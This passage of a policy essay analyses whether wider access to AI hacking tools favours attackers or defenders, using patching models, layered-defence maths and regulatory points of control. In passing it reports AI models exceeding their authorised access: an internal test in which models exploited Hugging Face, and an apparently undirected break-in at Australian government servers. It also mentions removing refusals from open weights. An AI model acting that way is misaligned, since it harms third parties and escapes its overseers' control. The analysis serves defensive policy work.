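For the middle, a simplified example with invented numbers illustrates Wroe's worry about the transition. Each side independently finds the same share, f, of the 100 flaws, and defenders immediately repair whatever they find. Attackers find 100f flaws, and defenders have missed a share 1 − f of those, so 100f(1 − f) stay exploitable. That is 9 flaws when f is 0.1, 25 when f is 0.5, and 9 again when f is 0.9. If f starts at 0.1, it therefore has to pass 0.9 before the world is safer than when it began, and on the way the number of exploitable flaws nearly triples.

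The effort an attacker needs follows the same pattern. If defenders have found 10 of the 100 flaws, an attacker needs to find only about 1.1 to expect one that the defenders missed, which takes a ninth of the defenders' effort. If defenders have found 50, the attacker needs to find two, which takes a twenty-fifth of their effort. If defenders have found 99, the attacker needs to find all 100.

Zuckerberg expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers, and sometimes better models. In the illustration, this helps only a little at first. If attackers find 10 flaws and defenders, with twice the effort, find 20, then 8 stay exploitable, compared with 9 if effort were equal. If attackers find 50 and defenders find all 100, none stay exploitable, compared with 25. Zuckerberg also wants AI companies to help governments repair critical systems and to show them new models before training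 ends. That would raise D before A for the most important targets. This is a sensible response to a dangerous middle stage, but a hospital or a water company would benefit only if it counted as critical.

### Where the model could go wrong

Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions: attackers and defenders discover flaws independently, nobody adds new flaws, and the number of flaws each side discovers grows in proportion to its effort. When they relaxed these assumptions, for example by making later flaws harder to find, the basic pattern still held.

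In 2005 Eric Rescorla argued that attackers were unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so defenders gained little by looking. That used to be a reasonable assumption, but AI seems to be changing that. Stenberg (2026) maintains curl, a program with many billions of installations, and describes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* how several people run the same AI tools on it and report the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports that different people are finding the same flaws more often.

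Garfinkel and Dafoe show that more overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find favours the defender. If both sides found exactly the same flaws and defenders always repaired them first, attackers would have nothing to use at any value of f. But overlap helps slow defenders much less, because it also makes an attacker more likely to find a flaw before it is repaired. For that reason, Anthropic will shorten the time it gives developers to fix a flaw before publishing it. From January 2027, the limit will fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, though Anthropic accepts that some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure, will take longer to fix.

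Programmers also keep adding flaws. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that AI coding tools increase security debt, the backlog of postponed security work. Defenders can reach saturation only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. They can also lower N by removing code that outsiders can reach. Halving N halves the number of exploitable flaws at every value of f, so defenders gain even if attackers search just as well. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who calls this "the one thing that reliably works", and describes an attempt to do it in 25 open-source projects.

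Some contests never reach the defensive stage. When a ship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, each interceptor may miss. If both sides fire twice as many, about twice as many missiles get through, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with a wall of interceptors. They leave phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password or money, for later work. Phishing may well be closer to missile defence than to software security, because someone who has ignored 99 fake messages can still fall for the hundredth. If so, perfect software would still leave much of today's internet crime, since most of the internet crime losses that Americans report come from fraud.

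### When owners don't install the patch

The illustration also assumed that every system installs every patch. Suppose instead that only a share s of systems install patches. A flaw that attackers have found is then harmless on a given system only if defenders have also found it and that system has installed the patch. The average number of exploitable flaws per system becomes 100f(1 − sf).

| Share of flaws each side finds (f) | All systems install patches | 90% install them | 50% install them |
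|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

When s is one half or less, the average never falls as f grows, so better tools on both sides always help attackers. The average also doesn't show that the gap between owners widens as f grows. At f = 0.9, a fully patched system has 9 exploitable flaws, compared with 90 for an unpatched one.

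Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives a rough idea of f. It cites CyberGym, an academic test on which models went from finding under 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. If f rose from 0.2 to 0.85, exploitable flaws would fall from 16 to about 13 where everyone installs patches, and rise from 18 to about 49 where half do. The real f must be lower, because the test uses known flaws and nobody has run the best models on all the world's software, but the same progress can still reduce exploitable flaws in the first case and increase them in the second.

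Patches can make unpatched systems less safe, because attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs. Murphy and Stone (2025) report in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that one of them used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from the published descriptions and the history of the code. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's similar argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. In the illustration, attackers at f = 0.1 find 10 flaws themselves and could learn of another 9 from the defenders' patches, so a system with no patches would have 19 exploitable flaws instead of 10.

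### Why so many owners are slow

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that rely on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. Many organisations seem to fit this description. According to British government figures they cite, 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. These figures make it hard to assume that s is close to one, though they don't give its value, since computers in a business without a policy may still update themselves.

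Large companies can be slow to patch too. On 6 March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a component for building websites, announced a serious flaw. The American credit agency Equifax began patching at once and thought it had finished within days, but it missed an old web application. Chinese state hackers got in through that application on 13 May. By the time Equifax noticed in late July, they had taken the records of about 148 million Americans, few of whom had chosen to deal with the company. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to inventory its computers accurately and automate its patching, but it had done neither in time.

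WannaCry spread in the same year through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. According to Murphy and Stone, it caused more than $4 billion in losses but earned only about $250,000 in ransom, so victims lost around $16,000 for every dollar the attackers received. North Korea may have had motives other than money, but the case still shows that an attack can do great harm while earning the attacker little.

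Most slow organisations have so far escaped serious attacks, and Murphy and Stone think this is mainly because skilled attackers are scarce and have better uses for their time. Suppose a break-in at a small dental practice has a one in ten chance of earning the attacker $3,000, so it is worth $300 on average. If it takes a skilled hacker two days, nobody will bother. If an AI agent can do it for $20, the practice becomes a target even though its security hasn't changed. The owner may have been reasonable to spend little on security when attacks cost more, but nobody will tell the owner when they become cheaper.

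AI could also help these organisations. Murphy and Stone accept that it could keep track of every machine on a network, which would probably have revealed the server Equifax forgot, and they expect defenders eventually to gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders. An AI agent could presumably also test and install patches overnight, which would raise s directly. This is the best reason to think wide distribution would help small organisations, since the dental practice could afford an agent but not a security team.

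But someone has to set up the agent and trust it with the practice's computers. Two-factor authentication is cheap and has been available for years, yet most British businesses in that survey hadn't adopted it. Every company's network is different, so Murphy and Stone expect many companies to take months or years to adopt the new defences. They point out that companies tend to spend more on security after an attack, and that if many are attacked at once, there won't be enough specialists to hire.

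### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Owners cannot install a patch until somebody has written one. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 22 May, it had disclosed 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6 percent (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12 percent. The share with a known patch doubled, but the number without one roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

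VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) sets 217 fixes against 37,966 findings, which would be a much lower repair rate of 0.6 percent. But the larger number counts candidates generated by the models, and outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The 217 comes from a separate ledger that seems to lag behind, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the public record covers only open-source projects, so it omits flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and others with access to Mythos find and quietly repair in their own products.

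So 12 percent is the better figure for open-source software, but it is still rough because some projects fix flaws without telling anyone, many of the reports are recent, and VulnCheck suspects that a bug inflates the ledger's count of disclosed flaws. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced. That is mildly reassuring about public flaws, but it doesn't show what attackers would do with the thousands that nobody has patched yet.

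Checking a report usually takes longer than writing the fix. Stenberg says it takes hours to days to work out whether a report describes a real security flaw, and that the repair is usually quick after that. According to VulnCheck, of 34 published reports that curl received from Anthropic's new scanning service, the project decided that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor, and it hadn't yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic has the same problem. By October its models had produced more than 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them.

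AI can write patches too, but not yet reliably enough for people to skip checking them. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research in which about half of the patches AI wrote for security flaws failed. Even a working patch may never reach users. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi describes looking for projects whose developers had fixed a flaw in the code they were working on but not in the version people had installed.

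Rich defenders have far less trouble keeping up. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Many of those issues may have been minor, so the count isn't directly comparable with the 629 open-source patches. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. A volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings can't afford to hire contractors, even if the bank depends on the program.

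According to Hendrix and Faler, people had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by 13 November, over twice as many as in all of 2025. They also link the mid-November outages at Microsoft, the aviation authority and several other organisations to rushed patching. If that is right, cautious owners have a good reason to wait before installing the next patch, so s could fall while f rises.

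Defenders do best when a software maker has staff to handle reports of flaws and can update users' copies automatically. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them highly serious, equal to almost a fifth of the highly serious flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users get such repairs without having to choose them. For a program like that, wide access to flaw-finding AI could plausibly favour the defender quite soon.

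### Many attempts against many layers

Organisations don't depend on flawless software alone. They also use passwords, firewalls, restricted permissions and alarms, and an attacker may have to get past all of them. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how well such layers hold up when AI makes attempts far more numerous. If each of n defences fails with probability p, a single attempt gets through all of them with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

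L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

This is the formula for the chance of at least one disaster, with pⁿ in place of q. Suppose each defence is weak and fails 43 percent of the time.

| Defences | 5 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 5 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | Over 99.99% | Almost certain |
| 10 | 0.1% | 19% | Almost certain |
| 27 | Almost zero | Almost zero | 0.06% |

Ten layers of defence keep the chance of a break-in from five attempts to about one in a thousand. To do at least as well against a million times as many attempts, the defender needs about 27 layers. Lohn finds this encouraging because each extra layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs, so a modest increase in layers can offset a much larger increase in attacks.

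That is good news for a bank, but an organisation with five such layers has a 93 percent chance of surviving five attempts and almost no chance of surviving a thousand. Going from five layers to 27 is a large step for a small business, and Lohn acknowledges that extra defences cost money, slow people down and annoy them.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent of one another, and that the defences are too. Today's mass attacks mostly repeat one technique, so a defence that stops the first attempt will typically stop the rest. Lohn's model is about AI agents that can make each attempt different. Until agents can do that, treating every attempt as independent overstates the danger.

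Treating the defences as independent has the opposite effect. Suppose one attempt in a million obtains an administrator's password that opens everything. The chance that at least one of five million attempts succeeds would be over 99 percent, whether the organisation had ten layers of defence or a hundred. NotPetya used stolen passwords in much this way to spread between computers that their owners had patched.

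Attackers may also learn from their failures. Lohn models attackers who keep trying until they break a defence and never have to break it again. Such an attacker always gets through eventually unless someone detects them. With 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5 percent chance of detection at each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers gets through is just under 5 percent. Doubling the number of defences, their strength or the rate of detection would cut that chance to around one in 100 million.

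With only five such defences, a single attacker would get through about 0.8 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of a hundred attackers would get through is better than even. If nobody looked at the alarms, every attacker who persisted would succeed.

### Has technology changed the balance before?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2023 that the offence-defence balance rarely changes much, even when technology does. Hackers have neither taken over nor disappeared, although computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Tabarrok also points to deaths in war per person, which swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even as armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. One possible explanation is that nearly every attacker is also a defender. An invading country has to defend the land it takes,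 so a technology that helps only with attack or only with defence may not shift the balance of power much.

But war deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. They depend on how often countries fight, how many people they mobilise and how long they keep fighting, and the balance is only one influence on each of these. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that machine guns and barbed wire made defence much stronger in the First World War, and that the result was years of attrition. The death toll alone could wrongly suggest that the balance had shifted towards attack. A flat trend in deaths could therefore hide large shifts in both directions.

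The explanation that attackers are also defenders fits countries better than it fits criminals. China has banks and power stations that other countries could attack, whereas a ransomware gang has a few replaceable servers and some cryptocurrency.

Tabarrok's evidence about hacking is stronger. Several decades of cheaper computing, and then the internet, didn't make most computers unusable. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who is confident that AI will. But defenders worked hard to keep computers usable. Murphy and Stone cite a forecast that the world would spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025. If attacks stay at the same level only because everyone keeps spending more on defence, the external cost has risen even though the balance between attack and defence hasn't changed. This record, like the good record of personal computers, also dates from a time when serious hacking took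 skill.

### One balance or many

In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Belfer Center, 2017), Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argues that the balance between attack and defence is meaningful only for a particular operation, with a particular goal, between particular opponents, and not for cyberspace as a whole. Slayton attributes attackers' apparent general advantage mostly to their simpler goals and to defenders' poor management. An organisation that continually scans its systems and installs updates can do much better than one that has the same technology but doesn't.

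Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, an American and Israeli attack that sabotaged machines in Iran's nuclear programme. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the programme by less than three months. Much of the expense went on learning how the machines worked. Engineers often pass on such knowledge in person and never write it down, so an attacker can't simply copy it from a computer. AI may reduce the cost of the hacking without much reducing the cost of this espionage.

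This is a good reason to expect sabotage of machinery to remain harder than theft, but an attacker can cause physical harm without controlling machinery. The ransomware attack that contributed to a patient's death in London disrupted only a laboratory's computers. In 2021 a ransomware gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and people across the South rushed to buy petrol. The gang said it hadn't meant to cause shortages.

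Slayton's approach also fits the evidence from 2026 better than a single answer would. Wider access to AI may soon favour the defender of a program like Firefox. For a business with an old, unmonitored server, it probably favours attackers for at least the next few years, because attacks are getting cheaper faster than the business's patching is improving. Such businesses hold other people's records, so Zuckerberg's claim that every system would become more secure can reassure their customers only if it is true of these businesses too.

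## Which controls can reach AI hacking tools?

A *point of control* is something that a rule can govern. Cars and guns have five: the maker, the seller, the user, the act of use and the surroundings. AI hacking tools start with the same five but lose some once a model's weights are public.

### The maker

Safety standards made every new American car safer without requiring drivers to do anything, but Congress exempted guns from similar standards. The closest equivalent for AI is to test a model before release, and to withhold it or add safeguards if it is too good at hacking.

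The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even when the weights are public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing mandatory. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines an American law that would also put outside evaluators inside AI companies.

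Safety concerns have already delayed some releases. OpenAI postponed its Astra model in August after it reached critical hacking abilities in testing (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). By late November, OpenAI listed Astra among the models customers could use without special approval, with its standard safeguards. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026) because it wanted time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

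A rule on testing models would not have applied to Artex, which contains no model. Testing can itself cause harm. In July OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models had exploited Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that no open-weight release was involved. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) wants safeguards to cover risky private use as well as public releases.

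The EU's reporting duty should help with such cases, but only if developers report them. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI didn't report an incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, and hasn't said whether it reported the break-in at Australian government servers. This may be because the law is unclear about which incidents must be reported.

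Even a model with safeguards is dangerous if attackers can prompt it to ignore them. While Mythos was still restricted, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledged that no developer that the company knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities as Mythos but more safeguards. Within days the US government, fearing that attackers would bypass them, barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order would have covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company cut off everyone for about two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A government can therefore cut off access to a closed model quickly, but defenders lose access too.

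Liability would make developers pay for some of the harm. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, calls for clearer federal rules on what care developers owe and when they are liable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think liability suits AI better than trying to judge risks in advance, but warn that the cause of a harm can be hard to establish.

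Suppose a gang robs a clinic using Artex and a Chinese model, through an account stolen from a bakery. The clinic could sue Artex's developer if it knew who that was, or the Chinese company if a court could reach it. The bakery is easy to find, but it was a victim too. A revised EU directive on defective products, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, but it compensates individuals, not businesses, and exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially. The victim also has to show a defect, and a model equally useful to attackers and defenders isn't obviously defective.

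### The seller

Background checks at gun dealers miss most criminals, who get their guns elsewhere, but permits that require buyers to apply in person seem to work better. AI companies have begun to use something like these permits. They block dangerous hacking requests from most customers, but lift some of the blocks for people who prove who they are and what work they do.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access that the company introduced in August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for people who attack systems, with the owner's permission, to find their weaknesses. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. Its standard model completed 1.5 percent of them, the same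 model under Blue completed 2 percent, and a special model available only under Red completed 95 percent. An impostor approved for Blue would therefore get very little extra help with the most dangerous requests. By late November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, and using a newer special model, GPT-6 Cyber, required further approval.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October. A lone researcher can get the lowest tier by submitting a government identity document and perhaps a selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A small firm that tests its clients' defences can apply for the middle tier if, among other things, it registered at least a year ago and employs two testers with recognised certificates. The highest tier is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews their applications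 with the US government.

Some Artex users have relied on stolen access, which Anthropic's rules also try to prevent. Every seven days, users in the lowest tier must replace the keys that let their software reach the model, and from 15 December they can't use long-lived keys at all. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the scheme to the checks banks run on customers, which continue after the account is open.

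These schemes let AI companies decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that this is a new kind of power in the security business. The companies can use this power badly. For example, Anthropic at first limited what organisations with Mythos could tell others about the flaws they found, even though those others often run the same software. Anthropic later relaxed the limits amid political criticism, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

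Smaller organisations don't always need approval themselves. Anthropic lets any customer use its ordinary models to review code and patch known flaws. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes supplying its cyber models to security firms, whose clients can benefit without applying for access.

All of this is voluntary. In *Acting in Self-Defense*, Williams wants governments to license any model that can break into systems by itself, as they license explosives. Sellers would have to keep audited access logs and set money aside for damages, and would face criminal charges if they deliberately leaked a model. A licence would stop a careless company from undercutting a careful one. But an anonymous developer like Artex's wouldn't apply for one, and a model, unlike explosives, can be smuggled across a border without anyone physically carrying it.

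### The user

Drink-driving laws and staged licences target the drivers most likely to hurt somebody. Future hackers are harder to identify, because many have no record and a defender may ask a model the same question as an attacker. Another approach is to put a small obstacle in every user's way.

In *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, Miessler (2026) argues that the most popular AI models, including open ones, should refuse to help someone hack a stranger or kill a spouse. He compares this to how we treat handguns and fentanyl. People all over the world can get them, but grocery shops don't put them next to the sweets, because we want some friction between a harmful impulse and the act. Miessler is arguing for a default rather than a ban, since he accepts that other models will help and wants everyone to have open models at least as good as the closed ones. He doesn't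 want the models that help to be the norm for billions of people.

Friction can work well even when people can easily get round it. In 1998 Britain limited the number of paracetamol tablets in a pack. People could still buy more at a second shop, but Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated in 2013 that deaths from paracetamol poisoning were 43 percent lower in the 11 years after the limit than if the earlier trend had continued.

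A ransomware gang's wish for money, though, doesn't pass the way suicidal impulses often do. A teenager who is angry with a school and asks a chatbot to wreck its network may well give up after a refusal. But the people behind the Cairn campaign, whose operations sometimes lasted more than 50 hours, would have tried another model.

Suppose 1,000 people would attack somebody if their usual chatbot agreed to help. When it refuses, 900 give up and 100 find another tool. The number of attackers falls by 90 percent. But if each of those 100 does 20 times as much damage as each of the 900 would have done, total damage falls by only 31 percent. Refusals would still be worthwhile if they had few drawbacks, but they would do almost nothing to prevent a disaster that one determined person could cause alone.

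Friction also slows defenders. Many of them met frequent refusals before the approval schemes expanded, according to the August report from Axios. A volunteer who can't get a model to demonstrate a flaw may not be able to convince a busy developer that the flaw is real.

### The act of use

Random breath tests catch drunk drivers before they crash, and murder laws punish shooters after they kill. The equivalents for hacking are monitoring by AI companies and criminal law.

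Breaking into a stranger's computer is a crime in most countries, including under America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990. These laws apply whichever tool the hacker uses, so they cover people who download a model as well as people who rent one. But hackers are hard to catch. In 2024 police from several countries seized the servers of the ransomware gang LockBit, and American prosecutors charged its alleged leader, a Russian, but Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. Israel arrested a man accused of writing LockBit's software and sent him to the United States in 2025. However, many of the gang's partners moved to newer gangs such as RansomHub, according to Williams.

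The UN General Assembly adopted a cybercrime treaty in December 2024 that would help police obtain electronic evidence from other countries. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. It could help against criminals who embarrass their own governments, but not against Vapor Panda, because no state will arrest its own spies.

AI makes the shortage of investigators worse. If hackers carry out 1,000 attacks a year and ten of those attacks lead to convictions, each attack carries roughly a 1 percent chance of punishment. If AI raises the number of attacks to 10,000 and police can still handle only ten cases, the chance falls to 0.1 percent.

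Criminal law also generally requires that someone intended the break-in, or at least knew about it. If nobody directed the OpenAI model that got into the Australian servers, there may be no one to convict. Accidents caused by AI agents are therefore mainly a matter for civil liability and rules on developers.

The company running a model can act much faster than the police, because it can notice an attack in progress and close the account. Anthropic requires nearly everyone in its verification program to let it keep their data for this purpose. Attackers can make monitoring harder by splitting an attack into harmless-looking requests, perhaps across several accounts, and privacy features can make it impossible. Zuckerberg wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, but his proposed private mode would prevent Meta from doing so.

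### The surroundings

Safer software can protect people whatever AI model an attacker has, just as roundabouts made junctions safer even for people who drive badly. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that sell software and connected devices, from web browsers to baby monitors, to design them securely and sell them without known exploitable flaws. Companies must also supply security updates for as long as people will probably use the product, which normally means at least five years. Where practical, updates must install automatically by default.

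In the illustration of attack and defence above, secure design lowers the number of flaws and automatic updates raise the share of systems that install patches. The Act also requires companies to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. That duty began on 11 September 2026, and most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

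The Act will do little to secure old equipment, such as an ageing server in a dental practice. It mostly exempts products that were on sale before December 2027, unless the maker substantially changes them. It also exempts volunteers who write free software outside any business. Because it regulates sellers, an owner who switches off updates doesn't violate it. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires hospitals, power companies and other important organisations to manage their security, but it excludes most firms with fewer than 50 employees.

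Organisations that are slow to patch need help more than fines. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for patching open-source software. This would be nearly $8,000 for each of the roughly 4,500 flaws that Anthropic had reported and not yet seen fixed by November. But if the credits pay for more AI use, they won't pay for maintainers' time, which is what most projects lack. SecurityWeek mentions another $4 million in direct donations and other support, and reports that some of the new grants will fund scanning and patching methods that other projects can reuse.

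More secure computer systems can't stop someone from tricking an employee into sending money, and software makers can't patch a flaw that only an attacker knows about. Some precautions still help after a break-in. A clinic with a recent offline backup can restore its files without paying a ransom, though the attackers may still publish its patients' records.

### What an open-weight release takes away

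The table compares what each point of control can do before and after a company publishes a model's weights.

| Point of control | While the company runs the model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Can add safeguards or withdraw the model | Can improve only the next version |
| Seller | Can check each customer | Has no customers to check, since anyone can copy the file |
| User | Meets refusals that are hard to remove | Can remove the refusals, or download a copy without them |
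| Act of use | Company can watch for attacks, and police can ask for its records | Police can investigate, usually without such records |
| Surroundings | Patches and backups work | Patches and backups work equally well |

An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June would do very little to stop people using a model they had already downloaded. Because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, many users rent it or pay a company to run the model for them, and those companies could still watch for attacks. But several companies can offer the same model, and an attacker can move to whichever one checks its customers least.

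Most people who download a model never alter it, so default refusals will still deter some misuse. But once one person has removed the refusals and shared the modified model, everyone else only needs to find that version.

### How long does the delay last?

Controls on makers and sellers can delay the spread of a hacking ability, even if they can't keep it scarce for ever. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that abilities spread because the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

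That is a 200-fold fall in four years, or a halving of the cost about every six months. Suppose the cost of training a model that can break into company networks falls at the same rate, starting from $1 billion. A developer with $100 million could train one after about 21 months, and a developer with $10 million could after three and a half years. Pilz and colleagues call this the "access effect". There is also a "performance effect", because the developer with $1 billion can use the same improvements to build a better model. Rich developers therefore tend to reach dangerous abilities first, and may be able to use their newer models to defend against the older ones.

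In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner proposes treating the gap as an "adaptation buffer", a period when we know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner distinguishes the best model at any time, which only a few developers can build, from a fixed level of ability, such as that needed to break into a power grid, which gets cheaper to reach every year. Keeping that ability away from everyone would be like controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb needed less uranium each year. Governments would have to monitor more and more people, eventually including ordinary households.

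The buffer now seems much shorter than 21 months. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and, according to Fortune (2026), had no plans to make that version generally available. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that by late July, about three and a half months later, a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, was approaching the performance of the leading American models. But it had not yet matched them, and the comparison was of general performance rather than hacking ability. In November, seven months after the announcement, Rubin of Unit 42 still described open-weight models as only getting close to the frontier in hacking. The frontier had moved since April, so open-weight models may have passed the original Mythos by then.

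A delay of four to eight months is a reasonable estimate from this evidence, though it could be longer if no open-weight model yet matches what Mythos could do in April. Testing each new open-weight model on the 32-step network attack that Mythos completed, and recording when one first succeeds, would give a better measurement.

The delay is short partly because followers can train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. The White House has accused Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, of distilling Fable, according to The Next Web. Fable became available in June, so if the accusation is true, a limited release of Mythos without any release of Fable might have delayed Kimi K3.

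At their present pace, defenders need far longer than eight months to patch the flaws already found. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of flaws found by Anthropic in open-source software that had a known patch rose by 532, or about 100 a month. At that rate, patching the rest would take nearly four years, even if nobody reported another flaw. Some projects patch without telling Anthropic, so the true time is probably shorter. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start 20 months after the Mythos announcement.

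One way to lengthen the buffer is to start it earlier. Zuckerberg's plan to give the government unfinished versions of new models, called training checkpoints, would do this. If the government received a useful checkpoint two months before a model's release, and open-weight models caught up six months after the release, defenders would have eight months instead of six. Zuckerberg likes this plan because it needn't delay the public's access, and he worries that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead.

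Zuckerberg also says that Meta will soon resume releasing open models. If one of those were the most capable model in the world, the buffer would be only the two months before its release, without the six months it takes others to catch up. An unfinished model may also miss flaws that the finished one finds. Government engineers can write a patch for a water company's software, but they can't make the company install it.

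Toner warns that a buffer can disappear if someone finds a way to make already-public models much better at hacking. Artex comes close to this, since it got more out of models that attackers already had.

### Resilience first, or limits first?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Limits on access depend on a single barrier, which one cheaper training method could break. To maintain it, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and eventually perhaps research. Those restrictions would burden companies and users who had harmed nobody. Spending on resilience, such as protecting a hospital,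 does some good regardless of who gets the model.

They also cite the precedent of automated tools, which have been better than people at finding certain flaws for years and which anyone can download. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the tools became mainly defensive. This is encouraging, but a skilled person usually still had to turn the flaw into an attack, and Artex with a good model can do much of that work too.

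Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition. They think schools, hospitals and small government agencies are at real risk, and want them to get AI-assisted security testing. They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run. In their view, resilience has been neglected because it takes legislation, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can give an AI company an order. This explanation is convincing, but the same obstacles are a reason to doubt that resilience will be in place within a few months.

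People who would limit access first can also argue from speed. An attacker can use a new model on the day it appears, while a hospital may need a year to change its systems. An unnecessary delay is also easier to correct than a premature release, because a government can allow a delayed release later but nobody can recall published weights. And if a single person could cause the harm, every month without wide access has some value.

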